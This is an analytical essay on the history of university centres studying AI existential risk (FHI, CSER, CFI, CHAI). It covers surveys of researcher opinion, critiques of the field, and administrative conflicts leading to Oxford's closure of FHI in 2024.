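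Defenders can reply that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had warned about intelligent machines long before effective altruism or longtermism existed. Most of the AI researchers who gave Grace's team their estimates had no evident connection with either. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because a founder was discredited, but not to Cremer and Kemp, who accepted the danger and objected to how a narrow group was studying it.

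Some defenders were less willing to argue. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared doubts about AI risk with other scientific scepticism and suggested ways of reducing them among AI researchers. This approach treats disagreement as a problem to fix, although many of the doubters knew as much about AI as anyone. Pedro Domingos, a well-known machine-learning researcher, dismissed fears of superintelligence and was also sceptical of AI ethics, according to *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017).

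Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich have provided some direct evidence on the old complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They had people read texts about existential threats from AI and then asked what worried them. The texts increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Because the experiment measured only readers' worries, it can't show whether a grant for research on superintelligence leaves less money for research on bias, which is what an academic critic would most want to know.

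Bo and colleagues found that part of the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics is about methods. They surveyed 93 researchers from both fields, most of them through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17. Nearly everyone agreed that studies of real people produce valuable evidence about AI's harms. But researchers with technical backgrounds valued such studies less than the others, and worked less often with people from other disciplines. A conference that brings both fields together probably attracts the people who get on best, so the wider field may be more divided.

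Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh thought linking AI safety so closely to extinction made the divide worse, because researchers who cared about safe systems but doubted the predictions of extinction felt the field was not for them. If they were right, by 2025 the subject the centres had worked to make respectable was putting off some of the colleagues they needed.

### Progress in AI as a rival explanation

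The centres may deserve less credit for changing academic opinion than their supporters think. In the same years, AI improved enormously, *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and rich donors arrived. Comparing dates can help separate these causes, but only roughly.

| Date | Centres, book and donors | AI | Evidence of opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | | | About half of Michie's respondents call the risk of takeover negligible |
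| 2005–06 | FHI opens | | At a conference for AI's 50th anniversary, 82% say machines will need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or never will |
| 2012–13 | Founders announce CSER | Deep learning begins to take off | Most cited authors give catastrophe an 8% chance on average |
| 2014–15 | *Superintelligence*; Russell's open letter; Elon Musk's donation | | Thousands of researchers sign the letter |
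| March to June 2016 | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go | Etzioni's survey; 70% tell Grace and colleagues that Russell's problem matters |
| August 2016 to 2018 | CHAI and CFI open; Open Philanthropy's large grants to FHI | | |
| 2022–23 | | ChatGPT | Hundreds of prominent people sign a statement on extinction; median estimate is 5% |

CHAI and CFI can't have influenced the results of the 2016 survey, because neither had opened when researchers answered it. FHI and CSER were already open, but Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of the highly cited authors they polled in 2013 had never heard of either centre. The field had also begun to consider the subject without the centres' help. The AAAI's panel on the risks, which Russell had described to GiveWell, dated from 2008 (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

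Donations explain the later growth of research better than they explain the first change of opinion. Sandberg says that FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy's large grants came in 2017 and 2018, when most AI researchers already accepted that Russell's problem was real. The money then allowed more people to work on the problem, which presumably made the work look more normal to their colleagues.

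The influence of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was only partly separate from that of the centres, because he wrote it at FHI over about five years. A study group there discussed the drafts, and Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey were doing related technical work at the same institute. Bostrom might have written something like it in an ordinary philosophy post, but he would have had to fit it around teaching.

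Progress in AI is the strongest candidate for explaining why colleagues took the centres' subject more seriously. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of researchers said that machine learning had advanced faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and the median career was only six years long. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI's panel and later joined CHAI, told colleagues in slides for the Future of Life Institute that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching. He linked the field's momentum to better techniques and unprecedented commercial interest. The signatures of 2023 came within months of ChatGPT's release, although the centres had been making much the same case for years. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers, that year put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent.

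The history of AI ethics also suggests that universities would have taken more interest in AI's dangers even if none of the four centres had existed. Research on fairness in machine learning had no equivalent of FHI, yet it grew quickly in the same decade and had its own conference by 2017, though having visible victims to study must have helped. Bo and colleagues say that both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI.

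The typical researcher put the chance of the worst outcome at about 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023, despite ChatGPT, the book, the donors and the centres. None of the explanations accounts well for this. The number of academics willing to discuss the risk in public and work on it changed more. The centres probably contributed to that change, because researchers alarmed by ChatGPT could find papers to read, people to ask and, at a few universities, jobs.

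## How university administrators treated the centres

Opening a research centre may take little more than a donor, a willing professor and a press release. The university must then decide each year whether to keep employing the centre's staff, and different people usually make that decision. Oxford welcomed FHI in 2005 and closed it in 2024, although its subject had become far more respectable in the meantime.

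### What administrators gained

The universities' most obvious gain was money. The University of Cambridge mentioned the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million in the first sentence of *The future of intelligence* (2015), its announcement of CFI. Oxford had gained even more from James Martin, though only a small part of his gift went to FHI.

The centres also gave administrators evidence that their university's research was useful, which affects public funding in Britain. Cambridge used CSER's policy work as evidence of this in 2021. FHI had also done a lot of policy work. According to Sandberg, its staff helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Toby Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General, and several junior researchers worked temporarily in government. FHI did much of this while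 it was unable to hire.

Official announcements are weak evidence of what administrators thought. When Cambridge announced CSER and CFI, it relied largely on the founders to explain why the subject mattered. These announcements show that the University was happy to publicise its professors' projects, which takes very little effort.

Cambridge gave a more direct endorsement in November 2023, when it opened its Institute for Technology and Humanity, with CSER and CFI as two of its three centres. In the University's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, said the institute showed that Cambridge was "rising to this challenge" of preventing technology from overwhelming people. She did not mention extinction, and the third centre works on projects such as software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. But she was willing to promote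 an institute that included a centre for existential risk.

In 2016, Berkeley accepted and took responsibility for CHAI's first grant, $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. This shows that the university was willing to host the centre, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because universities seldom turn down that much money for a well-known professor.

### The 308 emails and the £13.3 million

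Sandberg's best-known complaint about Oxford is that it took 308 emails to get the Philosophy Faculty to release one small, already approved grant. One of FHI's administrators turned this into a joke unit of work, "the Oxford". If each email took five minutes, one Oxford would be nearly 26 hours, or more than three working days. Most grants were probably easier, since people tend to joke about their worst cases.

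Large grants caused a different problem. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the roughly £4 million that Sandberg lists as FHI's main income between 2005 and 2016. FHI could spend the money largely as it liked, but research institutes mostly spend money on staff, and the Faculty had to process every appointment.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. If all had two- or three-year contracts, the institute would have needed between 13 and 20 renewals or replacements a year to stay the same size. Its preference for short contracts therefore created a good deal of the paperwork it complained about. Because of the Faculty's shortage of administrators and the later freeze, much of the £13.3 million remained unspent.

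Sometimes the University could not accept a grant at all. In the first wave of Covid-19, FHI's Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to expand it to forecast for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but Ough reports that accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the University, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Universities have good reasons to check spending on outside contractors, but these checks can be too slow for work on an epidemic.

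The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Sandberg attributes it to the Faculty and Ough to the University, so it isn't clear which level of the administration made the decision. Ough says the freeze shocked FHI, but when staff listed possible threats to the institute in 2019, many named administrative trouble and some specifically predicted a hiring freeze.

FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

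### FHI's explanation

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Every former member of staff who spoke to Ough said the freezes were meant to throttle the institute. Several said relations had worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures kept arriving.

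Their agreement shows that FHI's staff sincerely felt under attack, but they were describing other people's motives. Timpson declined to comment, and the University did not answer Ough's detailed questions. Without the Faculty's account, outsiders cannot tell whether the Faculty wanted to get rid of FHI or was simply applying its rules to an institute that disliked them.

### What FHI did wrong

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run FHI's administration before he moved to Cambridge, blamed both sides. Ough quotes him as writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He had partly repaired relations with the Faculty, at least for a while. Since he was at Cambridge by 2015, the trouble must have started well before Timpson became chair.

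The offences that Ough lists were small, but each gave someone in the Faculty extra work and a reason to expect more trouble. Staff used Gmail instead of the University's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly bills.

Bostrom was not well placed to ease tensions with the Faculty. He usually arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and his staff avoided interrupting him. Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. By all accounts he spent little time on relations with the Faculty. These habits protected his research but suited him poorly to running an institute that needed the Faculty to sign every contract.

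Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised his intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research before FHI's relationship with the University. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some of FHI's allies, and it eventually reached the Faculty, though he had not sent it there. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt's criticism is especially credible because he admired the institute and wanted it to survive.

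In his final report, Sandberg similarly admits that FHI neglected university politics, several times sent messages that people elsewhere in Oxford took badly, and kept its informal way of working for too long as it grew. He recommends that any successor find "friendly local translators" who understand both sides.

FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that this was poorly received, unsurprisingly, since the request came from a donor and implied that the Faculty was the problem. Despite its generosity, Open Philanthropy could not secure a better position for FHI within the University.

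### Scandals and administrative capacity

FHI's public embarrassments came too late to explain the hiring freeze. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to give heavily to causes like FHI's, lost his business in late 2022 when a huge fraud there came to light. In January 2023, more than two years after hiring had stopped, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996.

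The email did make it harder to rescue the institute. The University suspended Bostrom while it investigated him and forbade him to contact his colleagues. His staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but Ough heard that the University refused to discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director. This lasted until August 2023, when the University told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. By then FHI had lost about seven months in which its director might have negotiated.

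Bostrom says Oxford told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. This is believable because FHI had outgrown its Faculty. It would also explain the freeze on fundraising, since new grants bring new appointments. But the unspent money could presumably have paid for more administrators if the Faculty had wanted them, and the Global Priorities Institute was still able to recruit. The evidence fits the view that the Faculty had limited time and didn't want to spend so much of it on FHI.

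### The closure

The way FHI closed suggests that it had little standing left inside Oxford. After the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, staff waited in what AI researcher Lewis Hammond, who worked there, called a "weird limbo". In March 2024 a university IT worker told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute shut on 16 April. Bostrom says he asked whether his email had influenced the decision and the University said it had not, which Oxford has not contradicted. In its statement to Ough, the University said only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI as a result. A spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report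 in the student newspaper Cherwell. The University also praised FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Taken at face value, this means that Oxford's administrators had accepted the subject but no longer wanted the institute.

### Cambridge's shared institute

Cambridge was moving CSER and CFI into the Institute for Technology and Humanity at about the time that Oxford's philosophy faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts. The Institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, which contains several faculties, so the two centres do not depend on a single faculty as FHI did. At its launch the Institute described itself as an "umbrella structure" that would let the centres continue their own work. The University has also advertised for someone to run it, in *Institute Manager*. Having its own manager makes the Institute less likely to overwhelm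 a philosophy department's office with administrative work.

Cambridge's fundraisers are seeking money for both CFI and CSER. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* and *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* refer would-be donors to the head of development for Arts and Humanities. A web page asking for donations takes little effort, but FHI's host had stopped it from raising any money.

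Teaching may do more to secure the centres' future. When the Institute for Technology and Humanity opened, CFI's master's course in AI ethics was entering its fourth year. CFI had just started a second master's degree and hoped to add a doctoral programme. By 2026 the institute offered both master's and doctoral study. Students pay fees and courses need teachers, so the University now has a reason to replace some of the staff who leave. CSER lacked this advantage when it employed only researchers on grants.

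The centres have also begun to gain more conventional academic posts. In autumn 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members across its three centres, who would teach that year. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists an assistant professor in global risk and resilience among CSER's staff. Such a post is better evidence of acceptance than a vice-chancellor's speech, because the University has to give the postholder work and assess it. It does not prove that Cambridge pays the salary, since a donor can also fund a professorship.

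The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) still needs donors. Its *Support us* page tells them that none of its work "would be possible" without their backing. By June 2022 it had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute was paying for the director's post when the historian Matthew Connelly came from Columbia University to fill it in 2023.

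### Berkeley's lighter load

CHAI needed less from its university than FHI did, because it relied mostly on professors and students already at Berkeley and employed few other staff. Berkeley's administrators could therefore support the centre without making many new arrangements, and they had fewer reasons to quarrel with it.

CHAI did not rely entirely on Berkeley's hiring system, however. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant for engineers went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit outside the university that could employ people to work with CHAI. Kulveit had wanted to hire outside engineers in a similar way. The arrangement suggests that university rules could be inconvenient at Berkeley too, and that CHAI's supporters had found a way round them.

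The evidence about Berkeley is otherwise indirect. It shows how CHAI obtained money and people, but not whether deans and finance officers liked the centre, tolerated it or hardly noticed it. The evidence about Cambridge also calls for caution, because most of the recent material comes from pages that the University and its centres wrote to attract students, staff and donors. Such pages are unlikely to include complaints about problems like delayed contracts.

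A lack of public complaints is not evidence that administrators approved of a centre. Oxford's disputes are well known largely because FHI closed, and Sandberg then wrote his history and former staff talked to Ough. People at a centre that is still open have good reason not to complain publicly about the officials who handle their contracts.

### Where the centres stand

The position at Cambridge comes from the University's recent pages, while the details for CHAI are older, from 2016 to 2022.

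| Centre | Administrative position | Main known funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | Closed in April 2024 | None |
| CSER | Part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | Grants and donations; the Future of Life Institute pays for the director until mid-2028 |
| CFI | Part of the same institute | Ten-year Leverhulme grant; the University is seeking more donors |
| CHAI | Hosted by the Berkeley AI Research Lab | Open Philanthropy's second grant, for five years from 2021 |

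CFI also appears to have lost its Oxford branch. Price listed the Oxford Martin School among the original partners, but the University's fundraising page now names only Imperial College London and Berkeley. FHI's closure may be the reason, since Bostrom led the Oxford group, but the page doesn't explain the change.

Two of the largest grants have reached their planned end at about the same time. CFI opened in October 2016, so its ten years of Leverhulme money would have run out in October 2026 unless the Trust counted from a later date or allowed an extension. Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to CHAI also runs to about 2026. If no new donor replaces this money, administrators at Cambridge and Berkeley will have to decide which posts to pay for from the universities' own funds.
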